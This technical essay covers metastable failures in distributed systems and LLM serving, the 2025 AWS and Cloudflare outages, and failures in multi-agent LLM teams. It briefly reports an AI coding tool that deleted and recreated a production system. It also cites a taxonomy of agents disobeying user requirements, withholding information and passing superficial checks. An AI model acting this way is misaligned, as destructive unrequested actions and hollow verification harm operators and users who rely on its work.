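The database example comes from *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022), which examines 22 metastable failures at 11 organisations, found by searching hundreds of public incident reports. Retries sustained more than half of them. Engineers' mistakes and hidden bugs were among the triggers in about 45% of cases, and load spikes in about 35%. The failures lasted from ten minutes to more than three days, most commonly 4 to 10 hours. Metastable failures also caused at least 4 of 15 major outages at Amazon Web Services over a decade. Companies mostly publish reports on severe outages, so the study is good evidence that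 these failures can do great damage but reveals little about how often milder ones occur. Some of the reports were too vague to confirm a feedback loop.

Retries can improve a component's local metric while making the whole system more fragile. *Metastability and Distributed Systems* (Brooker, 2021) says that adding retries lowers the daily error rate but can turn a small outage into a retry storm. An optimizer that chose retry settings by the error rate on ordinary days would therefore tend to allow too many retries.

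Huang and colleagues note that if each request can have at most R retries, retries can multiply the load by at most R + 1. A service whose normal load is below 1/(R + 1) of its capacity will therefore always recover, as long as the overload doesn't also reduce its capacity. With three retries, this guarantee requires running at less than a quarter of capacity, and few operators would want to pay for that much unused capacity.

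### A retry storm step by step

In *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures*, Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues (2026) simulated a retry storm with one server and one group of clients. The server can process 35 requests per time step. The clients send 30 new requests per step and resend each unanswered request every four steps.

A simplified calculation shows how this can go wrong. If N requests have been waiting for a long time and their timers are evenly spread, they add N/4 retries per step. The server's total load is then

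30 + N/4,

which exceeds 35 once N passes 20. With 100 waiting requests, the load is 55 and the queue grows by 20 per step, although the clients are sending no more new requests than usual.

The queue now holds several copies of many requests. The server takes them in order of arrival, so it spends much of its time answering requests it has already answered. It still processes 35 per step, but fewer of those answers are useful. New requests wait longer, and those that wait four steps trigger retries as well.

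The tipping point of 20 is approximate because the calculation treats N as fixed, while the simulated server keeps answering some of the waiting requests. In the simulation, a small surge caused a brief disturbance, but a larger one left a backlog that grew without limit.

### Components that destabilize one another

Farahbakhsh and colleagues argue that a metastable failure arises from a cycle of components that would each recover if left alone. They measure each component's distance from a good state with a number that the component's own actions never increase. For the server, this is the number of queued items beyond what it can process in one step. For the clients, it is the number of waiting requests above a threshold. A suitable threshold is (35 − 30) × 4 = 20, which matches the simplified calculation.

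On its own, the server's queue empties if fewer than 35 items arrive per step, and the clients' list empties if useful answers arrive faster than new requests. But when the two are connected, the clients' retries lengthen the server's queue, and the server's answers to duplicate requests don't shorten the clients' list. Farahbakhsh and colleagues call this cycle a metastable fault. They prove that, under their model's assumptions, a metastable failure can't happen without one. The fault doesn't always lead to a failure, because the outcome also depends on the order in which the components work.

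A retry storm is a clear example of an emergent failure. The server processes as many requests as it was built to, and the clients retry as configured.

The older account describes metastable failures as overload that sustains itself because a feedback loop either adds work or reduces capacity. Farahbakhsh and colleagues object that this describes the symptoms. They say it leads operators to turn users away when reordering the queue would be enough, and that it misses failures that don't show up as long delays and low goodput.

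Farahbakhsh and colleagues describe an incident at a large gaming platform, where a manager program kept a minimum number of servers active. After some servers crashed, the rest became overloaded and failed to send, on time, the regular signals that showed they were working. The manager put them to sleep and woke others. Sleep took effect at once but waking took longer, so the remaining servers became overloaded too. The number of active servers kept rising and falling even after the crashed ones had recovered. The researchers designed a new manager that delays each sleep command until the waking servers are ready, and proved that a model of it recovers.

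The objection about remedies is convincing, but the two accounts are closer than the paper suggests. Bronson and colleagues had already named the feedback loop as the root cause, because many different triggers can start it. The gaming servers were also overloaded, though the most visible symptom was a changing number of servers.

### Agents that crowd out one another's cache

*When Cache Pressure Becomes a Trap* (Lu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop that involves no retries. Like Claude Code, the agents resend the whole conversation with every call. In the paper's coding tasks, the median prompt had about 25,600 tokens, and about 98% of the prompt tokens had already appeared in the previous call.

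With prefix caching, a server reuses its stored work on this repeated text, which can cut the work of reading a prompt by a factor of up to 50. When the cache is full, the server discards its stored work on the least recently used conversations, which may include those of agents that are still running a tool and will soon send another request.

A surge can then start the following loop:

1. Extra sessions arrive, and the conversations of all active sessions no longer fit in the cache.
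2. The server discards some of them. When those agents return, it has to process their conversations again from an earlier point.
3. This extra work delays every call, so sessions take longer to finish.
4. New sessions keep arriving while the old ones are still active, so even more conversations compete for the cache.

The server in the experiment normally had about 42 active sessions, with 3.3 new ones arriving per minute, so each lasted about 13 minutes on average. If delays doubled that time, the number of active sessions would eventually double too, even if the arrival rate stayed the same.

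Lu and colleagues ran the model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B on two H100 GPUs, one for reading prompts and one for generating text. They replayed recorded agent sessions at the normal rate, then raised the arrival rate for ten minutes. The server recovered within twenty minutes after a 33% surge, but had still not recovered more than an hour after a 100% surge.

| | Healthy server | After the 100% surge |
|---|---|---|
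| Median wait for the first token | about 0.2 seconds | about 60 seconds |
| Cache hit rate | 95% | 27% |
| Uncached prompt tokens processed per second | 2,500 | 28,000 to 35,000 |
| Goodput for sessions arriving in the next hour | 138 per hour | 17 per hour |

Goodput, which fell by about 88%, counts only sessions that took at most four times as long as they would on an idle server and whose text arrived quickly enough. The server still completed 80% as many calls as it did without a surge, so most of the loss came from sessions that were too slow.

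The usual load measures gave little warning, because utilisation, queue length and memory use all showed ample headroom before the surge. The server was using a twelfth of its capacity for reading prompts, but the load was low only because the cache was saving so much work. As the active conversations grew, the hit rate declined slowly from 95% to 80%, then dropped to about 30% when the conversations reached roughly twice the size of the cache. Software that added or removed servers based on utilisation would not have added one before the surge, and might have removed one.

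Lu and colleagues used another pair of runs to test whether the leftover sessions were sustaining the failure. Both runs received a burst of short sessions at four times the normal rate. By the end of the burst, each had about 110 active sessions, 65 of them from the burst. In one run, the researchers then ended all the burst sessions, and service recovered within two minutes. In the other, they let those sessions finish, which took up to 25 more minutes. Ordinary sessions kept accumulating even after that, and an hour after the burst there were 2.4 times as many as in a run without a burst. This is strong evidence for the loop, because arrivals of ordinary sessions were identical in the two runs.

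### Why normal load is no longer low enough

Lu and colleagues describe the number of active sessions, N, with the equation

dN/dt = λ − X(N)/K.

Here λ is the rate at which new sessions arrive, X(N) is the rate at which the server completes calls, and K is the average number of calls in a session, so sessions finish at a rate of X(N)/K. The recorded sessions averaged about 33 calls, so with 3.3 arrivals per minute the server has to complete about 109 calls per minute to keep N steady. If cache misses cut the server's rate to 90 calls per minute, only about 2.7 sessions finish per minute and N grows by about 34 per hour.

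The finishing rate first rises with N, because more sessions make more calls. It peaks and then falls toward a low floor as conversations stop fitting in the cache. If the arrival rate lies between the floor and the peak, it equals the finishing rate at two values of N. The server returns to the smaller value after a small surge. The larger value is a tipping point, beyond which sessions arrive faster than they finish. A higher normal load brings the two values closer together, so a smaller surge can cause a failure.

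A stuck server can recover only if sessions arrive more slowly than it can finish them with a poor cache, and that rate may be far below its normal load. Lu and colleagues simulated a four-GPU server running at half the load that would overload it without a surge. After ten minutes at four times the normal arrival rate, the server recovered if arrivals then fell to 10% of the overload rate, but stayed stuck at 20%. After a 100% surge, it recovered at every load tested, up to 90%.

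In the simulations, surges of 25% to 50% were enough to trap servers that were already close to overload. Surges in this range do occur in real traffic. In two traffic records, scaled down to the size of one deployment, the busiest ten minutes exceeded the hourly average by 16% to 49%. However, all the hardware tests used one model and one serving program, and the agents worked independently. A pipeline in which one agent waits for another might behave differently, since the waiting agent's conversation would take up cache space.

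### Retries that leave work behind

Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *Cancellation Is Not Enough* that retries can cause a similar failure in a language-model server. They sent requests to vLLM, a widely used serving program, at 60% of its capacity, raised the rate to 270% for 107 seconds, then returned it to 60% for twelve minutes. Each client gave up on a request after 120 seconds and retried it up to three times.

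Without retries, the server recovered within nine minutes of the surge. With retries, none of the three models tested answered any request that arrived in those twelve minutes. If every request is sent four times, the load rises from 60% of the server's capacity to 240%.

Part of this work is for clients that have already left, but cancelling a request on the server when its client gives up did not restore service on its own in any run. Clients received answers to only 12% to 38% of the later requests. Zhang and Wang traced one model's requests to find out why. The queue held about 120 seconds' worth of attempts, so a retry typically reached the front less than half a second before its own deadline. The server started reading the prompt, the client gave up, the server cancelled the work, and the next retry went to the back of the queue. Between 79% and 85% of all the prompt tokens the server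 processed were for attempts it later cancelled.

vLLM's standard count of prompt tokens missed a third to a half of all the prompt tokens that the server processed, because it counts a prompt only when the server produces the first token of the answer. Software that used this count to decide when to add servers would have underestimated the load, much as utilisation did in the caching experiment.

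Recovery also depended on the size of the surge. All three models recovered from a surge to 150% of capacity, which left a backlog of about 54 seconds. Two of the three recovered from 200%, which left a backlog of about 107 seconds. None recovered from 270%, which left a backlog of about 182 seconds, well beyond the 120-second deadline. Zhang and Wang ran each of these cases only once, so the exact boundary is uncertain. If clients waited longer before giving up, it would take a larger backlog to start the same loop.

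### Retry storms during failover

Agents that start at the same time can also retry at the same time. In *Failure Atlas*, Pandey and Singh (2026) ran 100 agents against a simulated model provider while testing a switch to a backup model. When the provider briefly returned errors, all the agents retried after the same fixed interval. Each wave of retries exceeded the provider's rate limit, and 25% of the requests failed permanently.

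A short fault can have this effect, as an invented example shows. Suppose the provider accepts 15 requests from each wave of retries and every agent gives up after five retries. Then 75 of the 100 agents succeed and 25 fail. If the agents had spread their first retries randomly over ten seconds, an average of ten would have arrived per second, and a provider that accepted 15 per second could have served nearly all of them.

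The test used a simulated provider, so it shows how the storm works but not how often one occurs in practice. Retries can also be expensive because providers may charge for text the model generated before a failure.

Automatic failover could cause the caching problem on top of the retry problem. If a router moves thousands of conversations to another host, that host receives a surge of requests whose earlier text isn't in its cache. None of these experiments tested this combination, but Lu and colleagues note that new cache capacity becomes useful only as it fills.

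### Comparing the remedies

With exponential backoff, a client waits longer after each failed attempt. Adding jitter, a random delay, keeps clients from retrying at the same moment. Pandey and Singh recommend both, along with a circuit breaker that stops requests to a failing provider. In Farahbakhsh and colleagues' model, backoff ends the retry storm because the gaps between retries grow until the server can clear its queue. But backoff makes some requests wait longer and doesn't reduce the number of attempts allowed per request. In Zhang and Wang's experiment, if all four attempts kept failing, longer gaps would only postpone the extra load.

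Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer to put original requests ahead of retries. In their example, the 30 new requests per step fit within the server's capacity of 35, so the server answers them all before they can trigger retries. It uses the remaining capacity of five per step to work through the backlog. This adds no wait for new requests, but the server must be able to recognise retries. OpenAI's Python library already marks retries with a count.

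Zhang and Wang didn't test that rule, but they compared several others. The table shows results for one model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, including what share of the requests made during the surge eventually got an answer.

| Remedy | Did service recover? | Surge requests answered |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | 51–53% |
| Limit retries to 10% of first attempts | Yes | 51–54% |
| Cap the server's queue at 100 | Yes | 41% |
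| Cap outstanding requests and serve the newest first, with cancellation | Yes | 93–94% |
| Attach each retry to the work already under way | Yes | 100%, nearly half of them late |

Attaching retries to work already in progress, which engineers call coalescing, suits agents that can't finish a task if one call fails. But it conflicts with cancelling abandoned work immediately. When the server did that, retries had nothing to join, and service didn't recover. Waiting ten seconds before cancelling solved this. Each feature makes sense alone, so a team that tested them separately could easily enable both and lose the benefit of coalescing.

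Limiting retries might still be better for an application that needs fast answers. With cancellation on, limiting retries got more than 99% of the later requests answered within 120 seconds, compared with about 89% for coalescing with delayed cancellation.

Rules about retries wouldn't have helped in Lu and colleagues' experiment, because the load came from sessions that were still active. A larger cache helps, but a large enough surge can still overwhelm it. Their remedy, BASIN, makes new sessions wait when the predicted sizes of the active conversations exceed a budget. It also uses spare memory on the text-generating GPUs as extra cache, and turns sessions away if demand stays too high.

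BASIN orders sessions by a priority that stays fixed until they finish:

priority = arrival time + predicted peak size / r.

Sessions with lower numbers go first, and r is 30 tokens per second. If BASIN estimates that one session will be 30,000 tokens larger than another, it treats the larger one as if it had arrived about 17 minutes later. Small sessions get through quickly, but later arrivals can't keep overtaking a large session forever.

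Lu and colleagues tested a simpler version on real hardware that ordered sessions by arrival time alone. On four H200 GPUs, it achieved 1.2 to 1.7 times the goodput of Continuum, the best existing alternative, and 2.4 to 3.6 times that of a server that relied on caching alone. On a two-GPU server where text generation was the bottleneck, it was hardly better than Continuum. In simulations, the full version achieved 1.2 to 2.05 times the goodput of the best alternative, but the simulator's estimates for competing systems were sometimes far off, in one case 2.6 times the goodput measured on hardware.

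Load shedding, which means rejecting some requests, works against either kind of loop. Operators used it in more than 55% of the incidents that Huang and colleagues studied. It is hard to know how much to reject. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, stuck servers finished sessions at only 20% to 31% of the overload rate, so returning the load to normal would not have been enough for them to recover. Measuring how fast the stuck server is finishing work gives operators a better target.

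### Predicting the danger

Testing every combination of load, queue size and retry setting on a real service would take too long. Isaacs, Alvaro and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing Metastable Failures*, therefore use a series of increasingly realistic tools:

- A queueing model tracks the queue length and the number of requests waiting to retry. It takes seconds to analyse, so engineers can check thousands of settings.
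- A simulation follows individual requests and takes minutes.
- An emulation runs on real cloud infrastructure, but with a dummy service that only waits instead of doing any work. It takes hours.
- A stress test of the real service confirms the most worrying cases.

In their example, a server handles 10 requests per second and normally receives 5. Clients time out after 5 seconds and retry up to five times. After ten minutes at 15 requests per second, the simulated server stayed stuck if its queue could hold 150 requests but recovered if the limit was 35. A full queue of 150 takes 15 seconds to clear, so clients time out before the server reaches their requests, while a queue of 35 takes 3.5 seconds. A longer queue loses fewer requests in a brief surge, so it is another setting that can look better on ordinary days.

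The emulation also got stuck with the longer queue, although its share of retries was 20% higher than in the simulation. *Formal Analysis of Metastable Failures in Software Systems* (2025) studies the same kind of retry storm mathematically. *Modeling Metastability* (Haeberlen, 2025) proposes a simple model for predicting whether a system has metastable states.

For agent servers, Lu and colleagues offer a rough test of whether the cache will fail before the memory for generating text runs out:

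C < D/(2f).

C is the size of the prefix cache, D is the memory for generating text, and f is the fraction of active sessions that the server is working on at any moment. The two-GPU server had room for 1.09 million tokens in its cache and 1.66 million for generation, so the test predicts trouble when f is below about 0.76. Agents that spend more time running tools lower f and so need a larger cache. A version of the model that also accounts for processing speed flagged all 17 simulated deployments where the cache failed first. It also flagged 8 of the 19 where the cache did not fail first, so a flag does not confirm that the cache will.

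Models that track only current totals can miss the effects of history. In Lu and colleagues' simulations, a server that had already collapsed had a cache hit rate of 26% to 37%, while a healthy one with similar demand for cache space had 81% to 93%. The collapsed server had lost the cached conversations it needed and had to process them again. Farahbakhsh and colleagues criticize memoryless queueing models on similar grounds. Their tool, Nyx, maps a system's behaviour by running a simplified program of the system many times from different starting points.

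Engineers also have to know which components to include in a model. Farahbakhsh and colleagues cite an incident in which an air-conditioning failure made a server overheat. A thermal manager put the server to sleep, and a load balancer classified it as idle and sent it more work, which kept it hot. A model of queues and retries would not have included this loop because the loop depended on the server's temperature.

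## Automation in two cloud outages: Amazon and Cloudflare, autumn 2025

In the incident with the overheated server, a thermal manager and a load balancer worked against each other because each acted on incomplete information. Longer chains of such interactions led to two large outages in autumn 2025, one at Amazon and one at Cloudflare. Most of the programs involved were meant to make the services more reliable. On 19 and 20 October, software that manages network addresses cut off one of Amazon's main databases, and the after-effects lasted more than fourteen hours. On 18 November, an oversized file for a bot detector stopped much of the traffic through Cloudflare, whose network sits between websites and their visitors.

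### How Amazon's database lost its address

DynamoDB is a database service that Amazon's customers and many of Amazon's other services depend on. To use it, a program first looks up the service's name in DNS, the internet's address directory, which returns the numeric address of a load balancer. Each region has hundreds of load balancers, and their capacity changes constantly, so software keeps the DNS records up to date.

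The *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025), from Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS), describes two kinds of program that update DNS. A planner monitors the load balancers and regularly writes a plan that lists them and sets how much traffic each should get. Three enactors then apply the plan to DNS. They do the same work in separate groups of data centres, so the failure of one machine or site can't stop the updates.

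An enactor checks once, before it starts, that its plan is newer than the last one applied. It then works through a list of endpoints, the names customers use to reach the database. For each endpoint it needs a lock, which only one enactor can hold at a time. It waits and tries again if another enactor has the lock.

On the night of 19 October, one enactor failed to get a lock several times in a row, and the waiting put it far behind the others. Craig Howard of the DynamoDB team explained what followed in a talk that Kazuya transcribed in *AWS re:Invent 2025*. With plan numbers like the ones Howard made up for his slides, the sequence was:

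1. The first enactor checks that plan 110 is newer than the plan in use. It is, so the enactor starts applying it.
2. The first enactor keeps failing to get a lock, while the planner keeps producing newer plans.
3. The second enactor applies plan 145 to every endpoint, then starts a clean-up that deletes much older plans.
4. The first enactor gets the lock for the region's main endpoint and replaces plan 145 with plan 110. It doesn't repeat its check.
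5. The clean-up deletes plan 110 because it is so much older than plan 145.

At 11:48 p.m. Pacific time, the main endpoint for Northern Virginia lost all its addresses. DNS lookups still completed without an error but returned no addresses.

The enactor's check for newer plans was correct when it was made but out of date by the time the enactor acted on it. The lock controlled which enactor could write to DNS, but didn't ensure that its plan was still current. Checking again before each write would have shortened the gap between check and write, and making the check part of the write, so that the write fails if a newer plan is already in place, would have eliminated it. The enactors already protected the lock this way. Every update began by deleting and recreating the lock record, and the whole update failed if that record had changed.

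The designers hadn't thought they needed this for plans. Howard said they had considered that an enactor might install an older plan, and expected the next update to replace it. But the clean-up treated old plans as unused, and this enactor had fallen further behind than the designers had imagined.

Even then, the other enactors should soon have repaired the damage by installing a newer plan, but a safety feature stopped them. Each update also had to save a link to the plan it was replacing, so that operators could restore it quickly. That plan no longer existed, and the code couldn't handle a missing one. An update had to make both changes or neither, so every update failed.

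Engineers had to step in. Hundreds of alarms were firing, and they took 15 minutes to find the one that pointed directly at the cause. They identified the DNS fault by 12:38 a.m. Many of their repair tools relied on the enactors, so they fixed some of those tools first. They had restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m., and customers could reconnect over the next 15 minutes as stored copies of the empty answer expired. By 5:38 a.m. they had switched off the planners and enactors in every other region, because the same failure could have happened there at any moment.

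Howard said that a unit test could run a million times without producing this sequence. After the outage, his team built a formal model (a mathematical description of every state the system can enter) and found that the original design was correct. Later changes to the code had introduced the fault, so a model built at the design stage would not have caught it. Outsiders still know little about the faulty code. Computer Enhance complains that only twelve seconds of the hour-long talk covered the bug.

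### Servers without a lease

EC2, Amazon's service for renting virtual machines, had still not recovered when the DynamoDB database came back at 2:25 a.m. In EC2, a manager program keeps a lease on each physical server, a temporary record that the server is under its control, and renews it by checking the server every few minutes. That check depends on DynamoDB, so leases gradually expired during the database outage. Virtual machines already running kept running, but EC2 wouldn't start new ones on a server without a lease. Customers got messages about insufficient capacity even though the servers were there.

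When the database returned, the manager tried to set up leases with all these servers. There were so many that the attempts timed out before they could finish, and each timeout added another attempt to the queue. AWS calls this congestive collapse. It also fits the definition of a metastable failure, because it continued after the trigger had ended.

AWS had no recovery procedure for this. Engineers tried several measures, then at 4:14 a.m. limited the incoming work and began restarting some of the manager's machines, which emptied their queues. Every server had a lease again by 5:28 a.m. AWS has since promised to test the recovery process. The tests need to let a large share of the leases expire at once, because a test in which only a few expire at a time would probably have passed before the outage too.

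### Healthy machines taken out of service

The delay in starting machines then created a large backlog in the program that sends each new virtual machine its network settings. From 6:21 a.m. the settings were arriving late. A health-check system was putting new machines into service before their settings had arrived. The machines failed their checks, so the system removed them, then brought them back when a later check succeeded.

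This back-and-forth overloaded the health-check system. Its checks ran late, which triggered an automatic switch away from whole groups of data centres and took more working machines out of service. AWS's monitoring detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. Engineers turned off the automatic switch at 9:36 a.m., after which all the healthy machines returned to service and the extra connection errors stopped. They turned it on again at 2:09 p.m., after EC2 had recovered.

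Removing a machine is safe only if the others can take over its work. If a service normally uses a share u of its capacity and automation removes a share f, the load on the remaining machines is

u / (1 − f).

A service running at 60% of capacity can lose up to 40% of its machines and still carry its load. If it loses half, the remaining machines receive 120% of the load they can handle.

AWS is adding a limit on how much capacity one load balancer can remove when health checks fail. Such a limit makes statistical sense. Suppose each of ten machines fails a check once in a thousand times, independently of the others. The chance that five or more fail at once is about one in four trillion. If five or more do fail at once, they almost certainly share a problem, which may lie in the network or in the checks themselves, and removing the machines won't fix it.

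Surfing Complexity's *Quick thoughts on the recent AWS outage* (2025) points out that the limit is more automation and could cause new failures. For example, if half the machines really were broken, the limit might keep some of them in service. The post therefore also argues for manual controls like the one engineers used at 9:36 a.m., and for people experienced enough to know when to use them.

In a related problem, Redshift, Amazon's data warehouse, started replacing machines when their credentials expired, although EC2 couldn't supply new ones. Some customers' warehouses stayed unavailable until 4:05 a.m. on 21 October. Replacing machines more slowly might have reduced the damage, but checking that a new one was available before starting would have been better.

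### Cloudflare's oversized feature file

Cloudflare's bot detector is a machine-learning model that scores every request by how likely it is to come from a program, and customers can block requests by score. A file lists the model's features, which are the roughly 60 traits of a request that it uses. Every five minutes, software rebuilt this file from a database query and sent it to all of Cloudflare's servers so that the detector could keep up with new bots.

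At 11:05 UTC on 18 November, engineers were changing the database's permissions to make one user's bad query less likely to affect others. Cloudflare (2025) explains that the change let users see information about a second set of tables underlying the ones they normally used. The query used to build the feature file didn't specify which set to look up, which hadn't been necessary before, so it now returned duplicates.

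The file doubled in size and exceeded a limit of 200 features, which existed because the traffic software reserved memory for the features in advance. Doubling 60 features gives only 120, so the published figures aren't quite consistent. Cloudflare also writes that the number of rows more than doubled, but doesn't give the final count.

Cloudflare was moving customers from an old version of its traffic software to a new one, and the two versions failed differently. The new one had no code for handling a file that was too large, so it crashed and visitors saw error pages. The old one kept running without raising errors, but it gave every request a score of zero, as if all visitors were bots. Customers who blocked bots would have turned away many real people, while customers who didn't use the scores noticed nothing.

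### Why the fault came and went

The permissions change reached the database's machines gradually. The query produced a bad file only when it ran on a machine that already had the change, so at first the files were good or bad at random, and the whole network failed and recovered accordingly.

Suppose a share p of the machines had the change and each query picked a machine at random. Bad files would then come in runs averaging 1/(1 − p) files. With half the machines changed, the network would fail for about ten minutes at a time, then work for about ten. With 90% changed, failures would last 50 minutes on average, with gaps of five or six minutes. Once every machine had the change, the failure became continuous.

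Temporary recovery was very unusual for an internal fault, so engineers suspected an attack. Cloudflare had recently seen a series of very large attacks, and its status page, which ran on another company's systems, went down at the same time, apparently by coincidence. Surfing Complexity's *Brief thoughts on the recent Cloudflare outage* (2025) calls the engineers' inference reasonable and says that unstable symptoms are generally much harder to diagnose than stable ones.

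The first errors appeared at 11:28 according to the timeline in Cloudflare's post, or at 11:20 according to its text. An automated test detected the problem at 11:31. Engineers first investigated a storage service that was returning errors because it depended on the traffic software. At 13:05 they let that service and a login product bypass the new version, which reduced the damage. By 13:37 they were confident that the feature file was the trigger. They stopped producing new files at 14:24, distributed an old one that worked, and restarted the traffic software. Most traffic was flowing by 14:30.

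A backlog of login attempts and retries then slowed Cloudflare's control panel until engineers added capacity at about 15:30. All services were normal by 17:06.

### Checking files that a company makes for itself

Cloudflare released new software in stages, starting with its own employees' traffic, and could reverse a release automatically if something went wrong. But it treated the feature file as configuration, and configuration changes reached the whole network within seconds. Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2025) describes this as a serious gap and says such speed is rarely necessary.

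The company also promised to check files it generates as strictly as files from users. In this case, a simple test for duplicate names or for more than 200 features would have been enough. By spring 2026, Cloudflare had introduced staged releases for configuration on products that handle customer traffic. If a server can't read a new file, it now keeps the old one or, if there is no old one, lets the traffic through without bot detection.

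These measures would probably have prevented the crashes. The zero scores are harder to catch, because monitoring only error rates during a staged release would have revealed no problem on the old software. Monitoring the scores as well would have made a sudden jump in the share of zeros obvious.

Cloudflare's programme of safety improvements itself caused an outage on 20 February 2026. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new automatic clean-up of network addresses that customers had asked to remove. Its request for a list of addresses awaiting deletion left out a value the server needed, so the server returned every customer's addresses and the clean-up began deleting them. It had withdrawn about 1,100 blocks of addresses, a quarter of the total, when an engineer stopped it after 50 minutes. Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would take,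 but not a program making changes by itself.

Cloudflare's clean-up deleted things that were still in use, just as Amazon's had deleted an old plan that was still in use. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, argues that cleaning up is always dangerous for this reason, although never cleaning up is risky too. Cloudflare plans a circuit breaker that stops changes when they happen too fast or affect too much. This would work whatever the reason for the deletions, unlike a better test of the request.

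### The missing signals

Surfing Complexity (2025) counts five reliability mechanisms that interacted in Amazon's DNS failure alone, and describes each as a good design decision. The table gives the purpose of each main component in the October and November outages and the information that might have kept it from doing harm.

| Component | What it was for | What it lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon: three enactors | Surviving the loss of a machine or site | Whether the plan was still the newest at the moment of writing |
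| Amazon: plan clean-up | Not running out of DNS records | Whether an old plan was in use |
| Amazon: saved link to the previous plan | Quick return from a bad plan | Whether the previous plan still existed |
| Amazon: server leases | Keeping track of each server's state | Whether an attempt could finish before it timed out |
| Amazon: health checks | Keeping traffic away from broken machines | Whether a new machine had its network settings |
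| Amazon: automatic switch between sites | Surviving the loss of a site | Whether the remaining machines could carry the load |
| Cloudflare: permissions change | Containing the effects of bad queries | Which programs relied on the old query results |
| Cloudflare: feature-file generator | Keeping up with new bots | Whether the file had duplicates or was too large |
| Cloudflare: limit of 200 features | Controlling memory use | Which earlier file it could fall back on |
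| Cloudflare: customers' blocking rules | Keeping bots out | Whether a zero meant a bot or a failed calculation |

Much of this information was already in the system. DNS held a record of the active plan, for instance, but the clean-up chose which plans to delete by their age. Giving each program the data relevant to its next action would have helped more than collecting more data.

### What carries over to AI pipelines

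Neither outage involved AI agents. Cloudflare's bot detector was a machine-learning model, but the fault was in a file the model needed, not in anything it had learned. Both outages also involved ordinary software defects. Amazon's code couldn't handle a missing plan, and Cloudflare's couldn't handle a large file. The outages are therefore weak evidence for emergent failures and better evidence about how automation can spread a defect's effects.

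A separate, much smaller interruption at Amazon in December 2025 did involve an AI coding tool. It affected one cost-tracking service in one region. According to The Decoder, the *Financial Times* reported that the tool decided to delete and recreate a system. Amazon blames access controls that a person misconfigured and says that any developer tool could have caused the same problem.

Agents will probably act on stale checks in almost the same way, and may do so more often because a single step can take minutes. Suppose the online shop's assistant checks that an order has no refund, then spends five minutes drafting a reply and waiting for the checking agent. If an employee refunds the customer in the meantime, the assistant may pay a second time. Asking the model to check again would only shorten the gap between the check and the payment. It is safer for the payment system itself to check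 at the moment of payment and refuse any refund on an order that already has one.

Routers that drop model hosts after errors can also remove too much capacity. If the router's own connection fails for a few seconds, every host may look broken, and sending all requests to the last one that still looks healthy could overload it. A limit on removals would help here, as it would at Amazon, but it suits slow or unreachable hosts better than hosts that give wrong answers. Keeping a doubtful model in service could mean paying out wrong refunds, not just failing some requests as a doubtful web server would, so the shop might do better to hold the requests for a person.

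Internal inputs to an AI pipeline should be checked as carefully as external ones. Optimizers write prompts, and other software rebuilds the index that a retriever searches, often without anyone reading the result. Checking the size and format of each new version before it goes live would catch faults like Cloudflare's, and keeping the last good version would allow a rollback. An index filled with last year's refund policies could pass those checks, so catching it would also require test questions with known answers.

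One small part of Amazon's outage is closer to this problem than the rest. Its customer support site switched to another region as planned, and could bypass a system holding account information if that system failed to respond. But the system responded with invalid information, so the site locked out legitimate users for almost three hours. A pipeline that changes models only after a timeout or an error has the same weakness.

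Cloudflare's rule of letting traffic through when a check fails would need more care in the shop. It is a sensible default for a bot detector, where a failure lets in some unwanted traffic. If the shop's checking agent went offline, the same rule would release every draft and refund unchecked. The shop could let replies about opening hours through and hold back anything that pays out money.

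## Errors that spread between agents and errors that agents share

A checking agent can be online and still let a wrong refund through. It may have received the same false statement as the writing agent and treated it as true. Or it may run on the same model as the writing agent and misinterpret the refund policy in the same way.

Controlling what agents read from one another can stop an error from spreading, but it won't prevent a mistake that each agent would make on its own. To tell the two kinds of error apart, a team can run the agents on the same requests without letting them see each other's work. If their errors still coincide, the agents share a weakness.

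### How teams of agents fail

Cemri, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, collected 1,642 traces from seven frameworks for building teams of agents. Six experts studied about 150 of these traces and derived 14 types of failure, and a language model then labelled the full set. The table gives each type's share of all recorded failures.

| Group | Types of failure |
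|---|---|
| System design (44%) | Repeating steps (15.7%), not recognising that the task is finished (12.4%), disobeying the task's requirements (11.8%), losing the conversation history (2.8%), disobeying the agent's role (1.5%) |
| Misalignment between agents (32%) | Acting against one's own reasoning (13.2%), drifting off the task (7.4%), not asking for clarification (6.8%), restarting the conversation (2.2%), ignoring another agent's input (1.9%), withholding information (0.85%) |
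| Checking the result (24%) | Checking wrongly (9.1%), checking too little or not at all (8.2%), stopping too early (6.2%) |

In one trace, a phone agent didn't tell its supervisor which username format a service required. The supervisor didn't ask, and the logins kept failing. In another, a team of agents called ChatDev wrote a chess program that passed review because it compiled, although nobody had checked it against the rules of chess. ChatDev also built a word game around a fixed list of words after the user had told it not to.

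Cemri and colleagues tried two fixes on ChatDev without changing its model. Clearer role descriptions raised its success rate on 32 programming tasks from 25.0% to 34.4%. Letting the team revise its work until a senior agent approved it raised the rate to 40.6%, a gain of only five tasks over the original 8. On a mathematics team, a better prompt raised accuracy from about 84% to 89%, but a new division of roles clearly helped with only one of two models.

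These results support the view that organisation matters as well as the model. The models are from the GPT-4o era, though, so the percentages are a poor guide to how often each failure happens now. Many of the failures, such as repeated steps, can also happen with a single agent. The taxonomy shows that teams of agents often fail to stop errors, but it doesn't measure how far an error spreads between agents.

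### One false claim in six frameworks

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured how an error spreads between agents by planting a false claim and counting the agents that came to rely on it. Every message arrived intact, so transmission faults did not cause the spread.

Their model treats the claim like an infection. Let sᵢ(t) be the probability that agent i relies on the claim in round t. Then

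sᵢ(t+1) = (1 − δ)sᵢ(t) + (1 − sᵢ(t)) × [1 − ∏ⱼ(1 − βsⱼ(t))],

where the product covers the agents whose messages i reads. The chance that one mistaken colleague convinces an agent in a round is β, and δ is the chance that an agent drops the claim. For a team of four in which everyone reads everyone, the researchers estimated β at 0.26 and δ at 0.10. An agent with one mistaken colleague then has a 26% chance of adopting the claim in a round, and an agent with three has a 59% chance.

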